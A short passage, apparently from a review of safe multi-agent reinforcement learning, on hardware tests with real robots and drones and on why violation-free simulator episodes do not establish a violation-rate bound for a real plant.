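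Some studies of safe multi-agent learning include real robots. *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) tests a method that needs no manual tuning of its safety bounds, both in simulation and in reality, and examines the gap between the two. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) flew small Crazyflie drones. Their learned policy is designed to avoid encounters between more than two drones at a time, because conventional control methods can guarantee safety only when few robots interact. Both studies show that such methods can run on hardware, but neither tested them in a working plant.

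Simulator episodes without violations also do not establish a numerical limit on the violation rate in a plant, because the calculation assumes that conditions are the same in the test and in later operation. A plant would have to count its own episodes from zero, and at 20 a day it would need 50 days without a violation to support the same limit of 0.3 per cent.
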